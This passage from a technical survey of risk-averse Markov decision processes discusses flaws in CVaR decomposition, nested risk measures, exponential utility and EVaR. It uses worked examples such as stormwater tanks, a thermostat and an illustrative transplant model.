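In this formula the designer chooses the levels to minimise cost, whereas before an adversary chose them. Choosing a policy and choosing the levels are both minimisations, so their order doesn't matter. The remaining maximum, over the next states, causes no trouble because the designer can choose a separate action for each state.

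In the example with states A and B, let α be 20%. The designer can permit a 40% chance of excess in A and none in B. At 40%, the gamble has a VaR of 0, and B costs 90, so the VaR of the total is 90. This is the optimum, since playing safe has a VaR of 100. The method therefore minimises VaR exactly, but VaR does not reflect the gamble's 20% chance of costing 150.

The entropic value-at-risk is a coherent measure that limits the adversary by relative entropy instead of capping each factor. Decomposition has worked less well for it than for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that the decomposition Ni and Lai published in 2022 gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. They give a correct formula for that case, but it also fails when used to choose a policy.

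### A level that nobody observes

*CVaR Optimization for MDPs* (Ding and Feinberg, 2022) describes the method as a game between a decision maker and a second player, who sees everything and sets the factors. The decision maker knows the starting level but doesn't observe the later ones, because a real process has no second player to reveal them. Ding and Feinberg therefore looked for policies that depend only on the starting level and the observed history. The counterexample contradicts their claim that the best such policy achieves the value given by the recursion.

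In a revised version, retitled *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, Feinberg and Ding (2026) accept that the recursion gives only a lower bound on the lowest CVaR. They now explain the gap by the missing information. The lowest CVaR is the best guarantee for a decision maker who can't see the later levels, and the recursion gives the best guarantee for one who can. In the example, these guarantees are 100 and 96. A real operator can't see the level in A, but one who saw it reach 100% could gamble to lower the expected cost to 60, so the second player wouldn't raise the level that far.

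Feinberg and Ding propose keeping the recursion but changing the criterion. Under their dynamically augmented CVaR (DCVaR), the second player can use only strategies that are optimal against a decision maker who sees the levels. The recursion computes the minimum of DCVaR correctly, and they give an algorithm that finds an optimal policy without observing the levels. They consider DCVaR more natural than CVaR because the second player no longer needs to know the decision maker's future choices. DCVaR resembles nested CVaR, except that the level changes from step to step.

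In a safety requirement, however, DCVaR can't be read as the average of the worst cases, as CVaR can. In the example, the second player's only optimal choice is to raise the probability of A to 60%. Playing safe and gambling then both have a DCVaR of 96, although the worst half of cases averages 100 under one and 114 under the other. A regulator who caps the average of the worst half at 100 couldn't use DCVaR to tell which policy complies.

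### One policy for every level

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) examines the simpler task of evaluating a given policy. The recursion is exact for a memoryless policy that ignores the level. For a policy that uses the level, the recursion can underestimate the true CVaR but never overestimates it.

They prove that the two figures agree only if every point in every run can have a level that meets three conditions:

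- The levels at the end of each run match a worst reweighting of whole runs.
- After each step, the new levels average to the previous level.
- At these levels, the policy prescribes the actions that it actually took.

In the example with A and B, the worst reweighting for the safe policy puts all the weight on A, so A must have a level of 100%. But the recursion's policy gambles at that level. The first two conditions therefore contradict the third, and this contradiction produces the gap of 4.

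Godbout and Durand also show that no single policy based on the state and the level can be optimal for every starting level. In their example, one state offers three actions, and a different action is best for each of the starting levels 25%, 50% and 75%. The level on reaching that state is 50% in all three cases, so the policy would have to take three different actions for the same state and level.

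A similar conflict appears with A and B. At a starting level of 50%, playing safe is best, and the worst reweighting for that choice raises the level in A to 100%. At a starting level of 100%, only the mean matters, so gambling is best, and the level in A is again 100%.

They conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each level of interest, and they say that methods based on the accumulated cost already do this. That understates what those methods can do, because Bäuerle and Ott's full table serves every level.

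### Which results still hold

The dual form, its link to model errors and the decomposition for a fixed policy all still hold. An engineer who has already designed a memoryless pump controller can use the level recursion to compute its CVaR. The recursion for choosing a policy is also exact at the two ends of the range, where it minimises the mean or the worst case.

Between those ends, the recursion's value is still a useful lower bound. An engineer who found the safe policy by another method would know from the bound of 96 that no policy could improve on its CVaR of 100 by more than 4. The engineer can use the bound to judge a policy only after computing that policy's own CVaR.

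Chow and colleagues' claims of optimality therefore don't hold. Hau and colleagues find the same error in later work, including a faster version of the algorithm by Stanko and Macek, an extension by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes to models with unknown probabilities, and a motion planner for automated cars by Jin and colleagues. The robot's 5 failures against more than 120 are still evidence that its policy was safer than the one that minimised the average cost, but they don't show that its policy had the lowest CVaR.

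Methods that carry the accumulated cost or the remaining allowance are unaffected, because they exchange two minimisations and not a minimum and a maximum.

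## Measuring risk afresh at every step

An exact method for minimising the CVaR of a total cost has to carry an extra number in the state, and the attempt to shrink that number can return the wrong policy. In 2010 the operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński proposed changing the criterion instead. He kept the backward recursion for the average cost and replaced the expectation in it with a coherent risk measure ρ:

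V_t(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + ρ[ V_{t+1}(next state) | x, u ] }.

Here ρ measures only the risk of moving to the next state. For a fixed policy, writing out all the steps gives a nested risk measure,

c_0 + ρ[ c_1 + ρ[ c_2 + … + ρ[ c_T ] … ] ],

in which each ρ applies to the next cost plus the risk of everything after it.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, give several choices of ρ. One is the mean plus the upper semideviation. Write m for E[V_{t+1}(next state)]. Then

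V_t(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + m + κ E[max{V_{t+1}(next state) − m, 0}] },

with κ between 0 and 1. Another choice is CVaR:

V_t(x) = min over u and s of { c(x, u) + s + E[max{V_{t+1}(next state) − s, 0}]/α }.

The computer finds a new threshold s for each state, step and action, so the policy no longer carries s from step to step as an allowance. If the cost of a step is still random given the state and action, it goes inside ρ together with V_{t+1}.

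### What changes in a two-step problem

The earlier two-step example shows how the nested criterion differs from the CVaR of the total. The first step costs 0 or 10, and the second is a choice between a certain cost of 5 and a 20% risk of a cost of 12. At α = 60%, the risky action has a CVaR of 0.2 × 12/0.6 = 4, which is less than 5, so the nested criterion selects it whatever the first cost was.

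| Action after 0 | Action after 10 | CVaR at 60% of the total | Nested CVaR at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| Risky | Risky | 12.33 | 12.33 |
| Safe | Risky | 11.17 | 12.5 |
| Risky | Safe | 14.5 | 13.17 |

The policy with the lowest CVaR of the total cost chooses the safe action after a free step and the risky action after a costly one. It ranks second under the nested criterion.

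The last row shows that nested CVaR can be lower than the CVaR of the total, so it isn't a safe upper bound. Under that policy, the worst 60% of runs are all those with a costly first step, plus the free-start runs in which the gamble then costs 12. The nested calculation replaces the gamble with its own CVaR of 4 before evaluating the first step, so that evaluation never includes a free start followed by a cost of 12.

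### Why the policy needs no memory

The nested criterion has a memoryless optimal policy because of two of the coherence axioms. Translation equivariance means that a cost already incurred adds the same amount to the risk of every available action, so it can't affect which one is best. Monotonicity means that lowering the risk at any later state never raises the risk today. A computer can therefore solve for the later decisions first, one state at a time, as it does when minimizing the average cost.

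A further condition is that ρ depends on the past only through the present state. Ruszczyński and Çavuş (2011), in *Risk-Averse Optimal Path Problems for Markov Models*, point out that we cannot expect a memoryless optimal policy if the attitude to risk depends on the whole past. An operator who wants to become more cautious after a large spill would have to include the spill in the state.

The table is therefore no larger than for the average cost, and the recursion computes the nested criterion exactly. This computational advantage is a large part of the case for nesting. The other argument is that Ruszczyński derived the nested form from a requirement about plans that someone reconsiders later.

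### An adversary with a new budget at every step

Since every coherent measure is the highest expected cost over some set of distributions, the recursion has a second form:

V_t(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + max over q of Σ q(x′) V_{t+1}(x′) }.

The sum runs over the possible next states, and q can be any distribution in a set around the model's transition probabilities. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies each probability by at most 1/α. For the mean plus semideviation, the multiplying factors can differ from each other by at most κ. If the model gives heavy rain a 10% chance in the next interval, q can give it up to 19% under semideviation with κ = 1, and up to 100% under CVaR with α = 0.1.

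Gargiani, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Semismooth Newton Methods for Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, recommend this interpretation when the transition probabilities are uncertain. V_t(x) is then the expected cost under the worst model in the set, and the set describes how wrong the model might be at each step.

The adversary for the CVaR of the total has one budget for the whole run, but under nested CVaR it can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 1/α at every step. The state therefore doesn't need to include the remaining budget. The adversary also responds to the action at each step, so the recursion doesn't reverse the order of choices as the faster method for CVaR did.

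Çavuş and Ruszczyński apply this form to the sale of an asset in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*. Offers arrive one at a time, waiting for another costs a fixed amount, and the seller can accept the highest offer so far at any time. The best policy is to accept once the highest offer reaches a threshold. The risk-averse threshold is never above the ordinary one if the adversary's set includes the model's probabilities.

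Suppose that each offer is 70 or 100 with equal probability and that waiting for each offer costs 10. A seller who cares about the average should hold out for 100, because this takes two offers on average, which costs 20 and leaves 80. With semideviation and κ = 1, the adversary cuts the chance of an offer of 100 to 25%. Holding out then takes four offers on average, which costs 40 and leaves 60, so the seller should accept 70.

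### Waiting for a transplant

The second example in the same paper simplifies a published model of liver transplantation. A patient can wait or have the operation now. Each month of waiting adds a month of life and ends in death with probability 0.00118. The operation kills the patient with probability 0.09218. If it succeeds, the patient's remaining lifetime follows death rates for the American population, starting at age 25 and ending by age 100. Çavuş and Ruszczyński chose the two probabilities for illustration and warn that they don't correspond to any real medical situation.

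They treat months of life as negative costs and use the mean plus semideviation as the one-step measure. Suppose that the patient dies this month with probability p and otherwise has a future worth L months. The present month and the future are then together worth

1 + (1 − p)(1 − κp)L.

At κ = 0 this is the ordinary expected length of life. At κ = 1 it is 1 + (1 − p)²L, as if the patient's chance of surviving each month were squared. The model gives the following figures (more months are better).

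| Policy | Expected months of life | Risk-adjusted months at κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 847.5 | 424.0 |
| Operate at once | 554.2 | 424.7 |
| Operate with probability 1.27% each month | about 579 | 427.6 |

A patient who wants the longest life on average should therefore wait. At κ = 1, however, if the policy can't be randomized, the patient should have the operation at once.

The decision changes because the penalty applies every month. The monthly risk of death while waiting is constant, and the penalty nearly doubles it, which halves the value of waiting. The value of life after a successful operation falls much less, from 610 months to 515, because death rates are low for decades and then rise steeply. Surgery is better by only 0.7 months, and at κ = 0.9 waiting is better again, so only a patient close to the maximum allowed κ should choose surgery.

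The best policy chooses surgery at random, with probability 1.27% each month, so a patient who survives long enough waits about six and a half years on average. Randomizing helps because the semideviation measures shortfalls from the average over both options. A death in surgery falls about 468 months short of the average when surgery is certain, but less when surgery is unlikely, because the average is then about 429 months. With a higher probability of surgery, the average would exceed what a patient has after safely waiting another month, so that outcome would also count as a shortfall.

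Çavuş and Ruszczyński describe the random wait as a way to dilute the danger of the operation, and they call the conclusion paradoxical and hard to accept in medicine. The conclusion shows a weakness in the one-step measure, since choosing at random makes neither option safer.

With CVaR as the one-step measure, randomising never helps, for the same reason as with the CVaR of the total. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in a preprint of the same paper, prove this for a wider class of measures that, like CVaR, can be written as an expected value minimised over a threshold s. A designer who finds random decisions unacceptable can choose a measure from that class or forbid randomisation. Forbidding it worsens the result in the transplant model by 2.9 risk-adjusted months.

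### Solving the recursion

With a fixed number of steps, one backward pass solves the problem. For discounted costs over an infinite horizon, the simplest method is value iteration, which repeats the update until the values stop changing. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor β. At β = 0.99, reducing the error tenfold can take about 230 passes.

Policy iteration computes the nested risk of the current policy exactly, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats. For the average cost, evaluating a policy means solving a set of linear equations. A risk measure makes these equations nonlinear and nonsmooth.

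Gargiani and colleagues explain why policy iteration converges better than value iteration. They write the problem as V − D(V) = 0, where D updates the table V once. Newton's method solves such an equation by replacing the function with a simpler approximation near the current guess, solving that, and repeating from the solution. Semismooth versions of the method allow the function to have kinks. Gargiani and colleagues prove that policy iteration is a semismooth Newton method, and they use the same framework to design three solution methods.

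The approximation is often linear. Here, that means fixing the current policy and the adversary's current choice of probabilities, which leaves only linear equations to solve. Under suitable conditions near the solution, the error after each round is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. If the constant is 1, an error of 0.01 falls to at most 0.0001 after one round and 0.00000001 after two.

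Processes that end at a goal and have no discounting are harder because an update no longer shrinks the error by a fixed factor. *Computational Methods for Risk-Averse Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2014) proves that versions of value and policy iteration still converge, and illustrates them on the control of credit limits. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) plans routes for a rover by expressing the problem with differences of convex functions, for which specialised solvers exist.

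### Ten small risks

The main objection to nested measures is that their conservatism compounds over steps. Suppose a process has ten independent steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The average total is 1. At the 10% level, every outcome in the worst tenth at each step costs 1, so each step has a CVaR of 1 and the nested CVaR of the process is 10, even though a total of 10 has a probability of one in ten billion. By comparison, the CVaR of the total at the same level is about 2.85.

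In this example, nested CVaR at 10% is the worst case, although the designer asked about the worst tenth. The same happens whenever α is no larger than the probability of the bad outcome at each step. A higher α helps, but nested CVaR can still be far above the CVaR of the total. At 20%, nested CVaR is 5 and the CVaR of the total is 2.42.

The answer also depends on how finely the designer divides time. The nested CVaR at 10% is 2.85 when the designer treats all ten steps as one, 3.81 with two blocks of five steps, and 10 with ten separate steps. The physical process and its costs are the same in all three cases. For the storm, changing the controller's interval from five minutes to ten could therefore change how cautious the criterion is, even if deciding every five minutes did not improve control of the pump.

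When a process has no fixed end, the nested value can be infinite. In an example from Çavuş and Ruszczyński's 2014 paper, every step costs 1 and the process ends after each step with probability p. The process is certain to end eventually, but its nested CVaR is infinite if α is at most 1 − p. If p is 0.8, for example, the process lasts 1.25 steps on average, and the CVaR of its length at 10% is 2.5 steps. But under nested CVaR at 10%, the adversary can raise the chance of continuing from 20% to 100% at every step, so the process never ends. Çavuş and Ruszczyński therefore require models to be "risk-transient", a condition that keeps the nested risk finite.

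### Milder one-step measures

A defender of nesting can reply that 10% is the wrong level for a single step, and that the designer need not use the same level for one step as for the whole process. Ruszczyński and Zhang note that any weighted average of coherent measures is also coherent, so a designer can mix CVaR with the expectation to reduce the caution at each step as much as desired. The next table shows the results of several one-step measures for the example and for a version with a hundred steps.

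| Criterion | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 1 | 10 |
| Nested mean plus semideviation, κ = 1 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Nested CVaR at 35% | 2.86 | 28.6 |
| Nested CVaR at 10% | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR at 10% of the total | 2.85 | 15.5 |

Nested CVaR with a one-step level of 35% is almost equal to CVaR at 10% of the total cost over ten steps, but nearly twice as large over a hundred. The nested value grows in direct proportion to the number of steps, while independent costs partly cancel over a long process, so the worst tenth of totals moves closer to the average in relative terms. A designer who wants to match the two has to recalibrate the one-step measure for each horizon.

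Even a calibrated measure can give very different policies the same value. CVaR at 10% is 2.85 for the ten small risks and 10 for a process that costs 10 in its first step with probability 0.1 and nothing after that. But nested CVaR at 35% is 2.86 for both, because positive homogeneity makes one risk ten times as large count exactly as much as ten separate copies of the small one. This holds for every coherent one-step measure, so no choice of level or weight can fix it. A sewer utility that cares about the total spill in a storm would want to tell these two processes apart.

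The problem also affects how mild a measure is. The mean plus semideviation with κ = 1 is only slightly cautious about a single decision between Steady and Gamble. But suppose a process costs 1 per step and ends after each step with probability 0.1. The total cost averages 10, and its CVaR at 10% is about 32. The nested semideviation criterion gives 100, because the adversary can reduce the chance of ending from 10% to 1% at every step.

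The stronger defence relies on the robust reading. If engineers have underestimated the chance of a cost, they have probably underestimated it at every step, and these errors don't cancel over time. Nested CVaR at 35% gives the correct worst expected total if the true chance at each step could be as high as 28.6% instead of 10%. A designer could then set the one-step measure from evidence about how wrong the transition probabilities might be, and wouldn't need to relax it for a longer process. This defence suits a doubtful runoff forecast better than it suits a requirement about the worst tenth of storms.

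### Learning from small batches

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an agent has to estimate the one-step risk from samples. An estimate from a few samples is generally biased because risk measures are nonlinear in the probabilities. For CVaR, the agent can avoid this bias by choosing s together with the action, because a single observed next state then gives an unbiased estimate of the expected value of s + max{V − s, 0}/α.

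For other measures, Ruszczyński and Zhang change the definition of risk to fit what the agent can estimate. In their mini-batch measures, the agent draws N possible next states and applies an ordinary risk measure to that batch. The risk is the average result over all possible batches. This average is a coherent measure, and one batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The simplest version takes the worst state in the batch. With N = 2, a step that costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has a risk of 0.19, the chance that at least one of the two draws costs 1.

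The agent must be able to sample several next states from the same state and action. This is easy in a simulator, but in a real storm the agent observes only one next state after each action.

Ruszczyński and Zhang's algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and usually takes the action that looks best. To handle large problems without a table of values, it describes each state-action pair by d numerical features and assumes that both the cost and the one-step risk are linear in them. They prove a bound on the agent's regret, which is the total extra risk over K training runs compared with always using the best policy. The bound grows with the square root of K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per run goes to zero as K grows.

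The compounding of caution reappears in this bound. For H steps it contains the factor

1 + N + N² + … + N^(H−1).

With batches of two and the storm's 48 intervals, the factor is about 280 trillion, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. With N = 1, the plain average, it is 48. Milder measures fall in between. For example, if the designer puts a weight of 0.1 on the worse of two draws and 0.9 on their average, the 2 in the sum becomes 1.1 and the factor is about 960. Actual learning may be much faster than the bound guarantees, but Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general, because other researchers have proved a lower bound of the same kind for exponential utility.

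A faster version of the algorithm usually reuses earlier choices of the best action instead of searching again. In a test where an agent had to assign eight workers to eight jobs that arrived one at a time, the faster version performed about as well as the full one after 5,000 training runs and took about half the time. The test used N = 1, so it compared the two versions under the average criterion and not under risk aversion.

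## Exponential utility and the price of exactness

Nested risk measures allow dynamic programming on the original states, but they can give different values to two processes whose total costs have the same distribution. Exponential utility depends only on the distribution of the total cost, and dynamic programming can still minimise it exactly without adding a number to the state. However, few people can say what its value means. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz still call it the most widely used criterion in risk-sensitive dynamic decision-making, mainly because it is mathematically tractable.

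The criterion is

(1/γ) log E[exp(γZ)], with γ above 0.

The exponential inflates large costs before averaging, and the logarithm converts the average back into units of cost. The result is the certain cost that a designer with exponential utility would accept in place of the random one. It approaches the mean as γ approaches zero and the worst case as γ grows.

Howard and Matheson introduced the criterion for MDPs with finitely many states in 1972, and the name "risk-sensitive Markov decision process" comes from their paper. In 1973 Jacobson applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs. Whittle and colleagues later extended the theory to systems that the controller can only partly observe. Smith and Chapman list applications to missile guidance, inventory control, vehicle suspensions and satellites.

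### Why the past drops out

Suppose that a storm has already cost a and that the remaining cost is R. Then

exp(γ(a + R)) = exp(γa) × exp(γR).

The factor exp(γa) is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. Taking logarithms gives a recursion on the original states:

V_t(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + (1/γ) log E[ exp(γ V_{t+1}(next state)) | x, u ] }.

The best policy is therefore memoryless. In the earlier example with a first cost of 0 or 10, it takes the same action after either cost. It chooses the certain cost of 5 if γ is above about 0.17, and the 20% risk of a cost of 12 if γ is lower.

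This recursion is also a nested risk measure, with exponential utility as the one-step measure. Its nested value equals the value of exponential utility applied to the total, so dividing the same process into shorter steps doesn't change the result. Exponential utility can also give different values to ten small independent risks and one large one, which no nested coherent measure can do. At γ = 1, ten steps that each cost 1 with probability 0.1 have a value of 1.59, while a single cost of 10 with probability 0.1 has a value of 7.70. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no other nonlinear criterion for the total has a recursion of this kind.

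With discounting, future costs are multiplied by a factor β, so the future term becomes exp(γβR) and the next step has the risk parameter γβ instead of γ. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out this drift. At β = 0.95, the parameter falls to less than a tenth of its starting value after 48 steps, so the best policy depends on time and becomes less cautious. Learning methods for this case are recent. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) describes its algorithms as the first Q-learning-type algorithms for discounted problems with exponential utility.

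*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) proves that, without discounting, a single rule for all times is enough even if the process has no fixed end, provided it is transient, meaning that it eventually stops. But the criterion can still be infinite. If every step costs 1 and the process ends after each step with probability 0.1, the criterion becomes infinite when γ reaches about 0.105.

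### What the number means

Exponential utility satisfies monotonicity and translation equivariance, but *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that it isn't coherent. It lacks positive homogeneity, so doubling every cost in Gamble at γ = 0.1 raises the value from 16.7 to 50.5 instead of doubling it. This steep increase may suit a city that fears large spills, but the exponential fixes its shape, and the designer can choose only γ. Like the weight on a variance, γ has to change with the unit of cost.

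We can also interpret the number using an imaginary adversary who changes the model's probabilities to raise the expected cost. Under CVaR, the adversary can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. Under exponential utility, the adversary can choose any probabilities for the same outcomes, but a penalty for departing from the model is subtracted from the expected cost. The penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For Gamble at γ = 0.1, the adversary raises the chance of the bad storm from 5% to 51%. The expected cost becomes 25.4, and subtracting the penalty of 8.7 gives the 16.7 above. This interpretation connects the criterion to robust design, but it is hard to explain to a city council what a penalty on relative entropy permits.

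Engineers more often interpret γ through the approximation

(1/γ) log E[exp(γZ)] ≈ E[Z] + (γ/2) Var(Z).

The approximation comes from expanding the exponential as 1 + γZ + γ²Z²/2, then expanding the logarithm and dropping all higher powers of γ. If it holds, γ/2 is the weight on variance, equal to λ in a variance penalty. The approximation is exact for a normally distributed total, but for other totals γ has to be small. Smith and Chapman's derivation also assumes that the averages of Z, Z², Z³ and so on all stay below one fixed bound. For a non-negative cost, this is possible only if the cost never exceeds 1. A designer can meet the condition for any bounded cost by choosing a larger unit, but γ then has to be small in that unit. In practice, γ times the range of possible totals has to be small.

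| γ | Steady | Gamble | Gamble by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.02 | 11.73 | 11.71 |
| 0.02 | 12.04 | 12.01 | 11.93 |
| 0.1 | 12.20 | 16.70 | 13.64 |
| 0.5 | 12.87 | 34.01 | 22.19 |

Gamble's totals have a range of 30, so the approximation is already poor at γ = 0.1. The first omitted term is γ²/6 times the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is large when a cost is rare and severe. The approximation therefore understates the kind of risk that a safety criterion is supposed to catch.

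Exponential utility has an advantage over the variance penalty it approximates, which can reward a deliberate spill. Raising any cost always raises exp(γZ), so exponential utility never rewards a deliberate spill, whatever the value of γ.

### The thermostat and the two tanks

Smith and Chapman compared exponential utility with CVaR on two systems. In one, a thermostat adjusts the power every five minutes to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C for an hour. The cost of a step is the number of degrees by which the temperature is outside this range, and it is negative inside the range. Random disturbances to the temperature have a longer tail on the warm side.

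The other system is the pair of stormwater tanks. The random runoff averages 4 cubic feet per second and has a longer tail towards heavy runoff. Smith and Chapman based the direction of this skew on simulations of a design storm in standard engineering software.

They computed the best policies for a range of values of γ and α, and simulated each policy 10 million times from each starting state. To minimise CVaR, they used Bäuerle and Ott's exact method and rounded the remaining allowance to about 1 °C for the thermostat and 500 cubic feet for the tanks.

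| System | States for exponential utility | Time | States for CVaR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 4 cores | 51 | 2 minutes | 51 × 67 | 25 minutes |
| Two tanks, 30 cores | 3,976 | 10 minutes | 3,976 × 491 | 136 hours |

For the tanks, CVaR took about 800 times as long as exponential utility. Smith and Chapman ran calculations in parallel but didn't otherwise optimise their code, so a better program might narrow the gap. One CVaR table also serves every α, whereas exponential utility needs a new pass for each γ. Even so, the extra state is a serious obstacle, because the gap arose in a very small network of two tanks, with the allowance tracked in coarse units of 500 cubic feet. Smith and Chapman conclude that minimising CVaR exactly isn't economically feasible for larger stormwater systems.

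### When more caution raises both mean and variance

Smith and Chapman tested, for five starting temperatures, whether raising γ lowers the variance and raises the mean, as it should if γ/2 is the weight on variance. (Their parameter θ is negative, and γ = −θ/2.) From 19.8 and 20 °C, the expected trade-off appeared over the whole range up to γ = 30. From 20.5 and 21 °C it appeared only below γ of about 1.25, and from 21.2 °C only below about 1.5. Even there it was too small to matter in practice. Above these values, both the mean and the variance rose.

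The tanks behaved just as irregularly. The largest γ that the program could handle without numerical trouble was about 1.

| Starting levels of tanks 1 and 2, in feet | Effect of raising γ towards 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2, or 2.3 and 2.3 | No consistent trend, and negligible changes |
| 2 and 5 | Mean and variance both rise |
| 2 and 5.5 | A trade-off at small γ, then both rise between 0.5 and 1 |
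| 3 and 4 | A trade-off over some parts of the range |

An operator can't tell in advance which of these will happen. The range of γ in which the approximation works depends on the system and the starting state, and Smith and Chapman could find it only by simulation.

Under exponential utility, the better option can have both a higher mean cost and a higher variance. Suppose option A costs 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, while option B costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. A has the lower mean (0.1 against 2) and the lower variance (0.99 against 4), so A is better under every variance penalty. But B is better under exponential utility once γ is above about 0.64, because B can never cost 10.

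Preferring B isn't irrational, since B also has the better CVaR at the 1% level, by 4 to 10. Smith and Chapman's result therefore doesn't prove that the cautious policies were bad at large γ, since they may have prevented some very costly runs. It does show that an engineer can't set γ by deciding how much extra average cost to accept for each unit of variance removed. The thermostat example is a greater problem for defenders of the criterion, because Smith and Chapman consider indoor comfort a natural use for it. Occupants want deviations that are small on average and don't vary much, which the approximation suggests the criterion will favor.

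The variance interpretation held in the setting that Jacobson studied. When Smith and Chapman gave the room linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost, the mean rose and the variance fell consistently from all five starting temperatures, for values of γ up to 30. They changed the noise, the cost and the form of the controller together, so the test can't show which change made the difference. It does explain how the variance interpretation could work well for control engineers for decades and still fail on a skewed, nonlinear problem.

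Even for linear systems, γ has an upper limit. If the cost is w², where w is a standard normal disturbance, the average of exp(γw²) is infinite once γ reaches 1/2. The criterion is then infinite under every policy, so it can't be used to compare them.

CVaR gave a more regular pattern. As α fell from 99.9% to 0.5%, the VaR of the optimised total rose and the expected overshoot above it fell. This is weaker evidence for CVaR than it looks, because lowering α has the same effects for any fixed distribution, so the pattern would appear even if the policy never changed. Smith and Chapman acknowledge this but point out that the distribution changes with α in their experiment.

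They also mapped the starting water levels from which the best achievable value stays below a limit. Even at γ = 1, the most cautious setting they could compute, noticeably more starting levels qualified under exponential utility than under CVaR at 0.5%. The numerical limit on γ may be partly due to the programming. Ordinary computer arithmetic overflows above about exp(709), and some totals were in the hundreds, but subtracting the largest value before taking exponentials avoids that kind of overflow.

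### A cheap upper bound on CVaR

An engineer who can't afford the enlarged state can still guarantee a limit on CVaR. For a non-negative cost,

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ E[Z]/α.

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the bound from the definition of CVaR as the lowest value of s + E[max{Z − s, 0}]/α over all s. CVaR therefore can't exceed the value at s = 0, which is E[Z]/α. Smith and Chapman apply the bound to sequential problems. Ordinary dynamic programming finds the lowest mean, and dividing that mean by α gives an upper bound on the lowest CVaR.

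The ceiling can be very high. At 10%, it is 115 for Gamble, which has a CVaR of 25 and can never cost more than 40. Smith and Chapman's version is tighter because it first subtracts a guaranteed minimum cost m:

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ m + (E[Z] − m)/α.

Gamble's total is always at least 10, so its bound becomes 10 + 1.5/0.1 = 25, which equals its CVaR. Steady's total is also at least 10, but its bound is 30 and its CVaR is only 14. The bound is exact when the total exceeds its minimum in no more than a fraction α of runs, because the VaR then equals the minimum. The bound is therefore accurate for a sewer that rarely overflows but loose for one that overflows in most storms.

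A low bound can certify a controller, but minimising the bound selects the policy with the lowest mean, which here is Gamble, so it doesn't make the controller more cautious.

### Searching over γ for the sake of CVaR

Designers can also avoid interpreting γ by letting the computer choose it. They state a requirement in terms of a threshold or a fraction of worst cases, and the computer uses exponential utility only to generate candidate policies.

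The link is an inequality known as Chernoff's bound. Whenever Z is at least t, exp(γZ) is at least exp(γt), so

P(Z ≥ t) ≤ E[exp(γZ)]/exp(γt).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives a cost that the total exceeds with probability at most α. The lowest such cost over all γ is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR):

EVaR_α(Z) = min over γ of { (1/γ) log E[exp(γZ)] + (1/γ) log(1/α) }.

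EVaR is never below CVaR, so a cap on EVaR also caps CVaR and VaR. The table compares EVaR with the mean-based bounds at the 10% level.

| Total cost | CVaR | EVaR | Mean divided by α | Same, after subtracting the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 14 | 14 | 120 | 30 |
| Gamble | 25 | 36.6 | 115 | 25 |
| Ten small risks | 2.85 | 3.52 | 10 | 10 |

EVaR is close to CVaR for the ten small risks and far above it for Gamble. This fits Marthe and colleagues' remark that exponential bounds work best for light-tailed distributions.

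Searching over γ minimises EVaR correctly, just as searching over the threshold s does for CVaR, but carrying a changing risk level does not. For each γ, the ordinary recursion finds the best policy. An earlier method by Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh uses a grid of γ values, which repeats a lot of work because nearby values usually lead to the same policy.

Marthe and colleagues avoid much of this repetition. They prove that the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with one optimal policy. In a typical model, moving from one interval to the next changes the action in only one state at one time. Their algorithm works backwards through the process and calculates how far γ can move before the best action might change. In one example it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a grid. The designer can then compute the actual CVaR, or the probability of crossing a threshold,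 for every policy on the list and pick the best. That policy is at least as good as the one with the lowest EVaR, which is also on the list.

The method was tested on a shop that holds up to ten items and orders stock over ten periods. The list contained 20 policies. The aim was to avoid low profits, so the table shows how many runs earned at most a quarter, and how many at most half, of the best possible average profit. It also shows the average profit in the worst 5% of runs, where higher is better.

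| Policy | At or below a quarter, per million runs | At or below a half, per million runs | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average profit | 111 | 5,730 | 31.45 |
| Nested risk measure | 1,540 | 1,000,000 | 30.00 |
| Best exponential bound | 23.3 | 3,280 | 32.28 |
| Best of the 20 policies | 12.6 | 3,260 | 32.54 |
| Best policy with memory | 0.63 | 785 | not reported |

With a policy picked from the list, very low profits were about one-ninth as common as under the policy with the best average, but still 20 times as common as under the best policy with memory. Demand varies a lot in every period, so it helps to take the distance to the threshold into account, which a memoryless policy can't do. Marthe and colleagues say that the gap can become insignificant when rewards are scarce.

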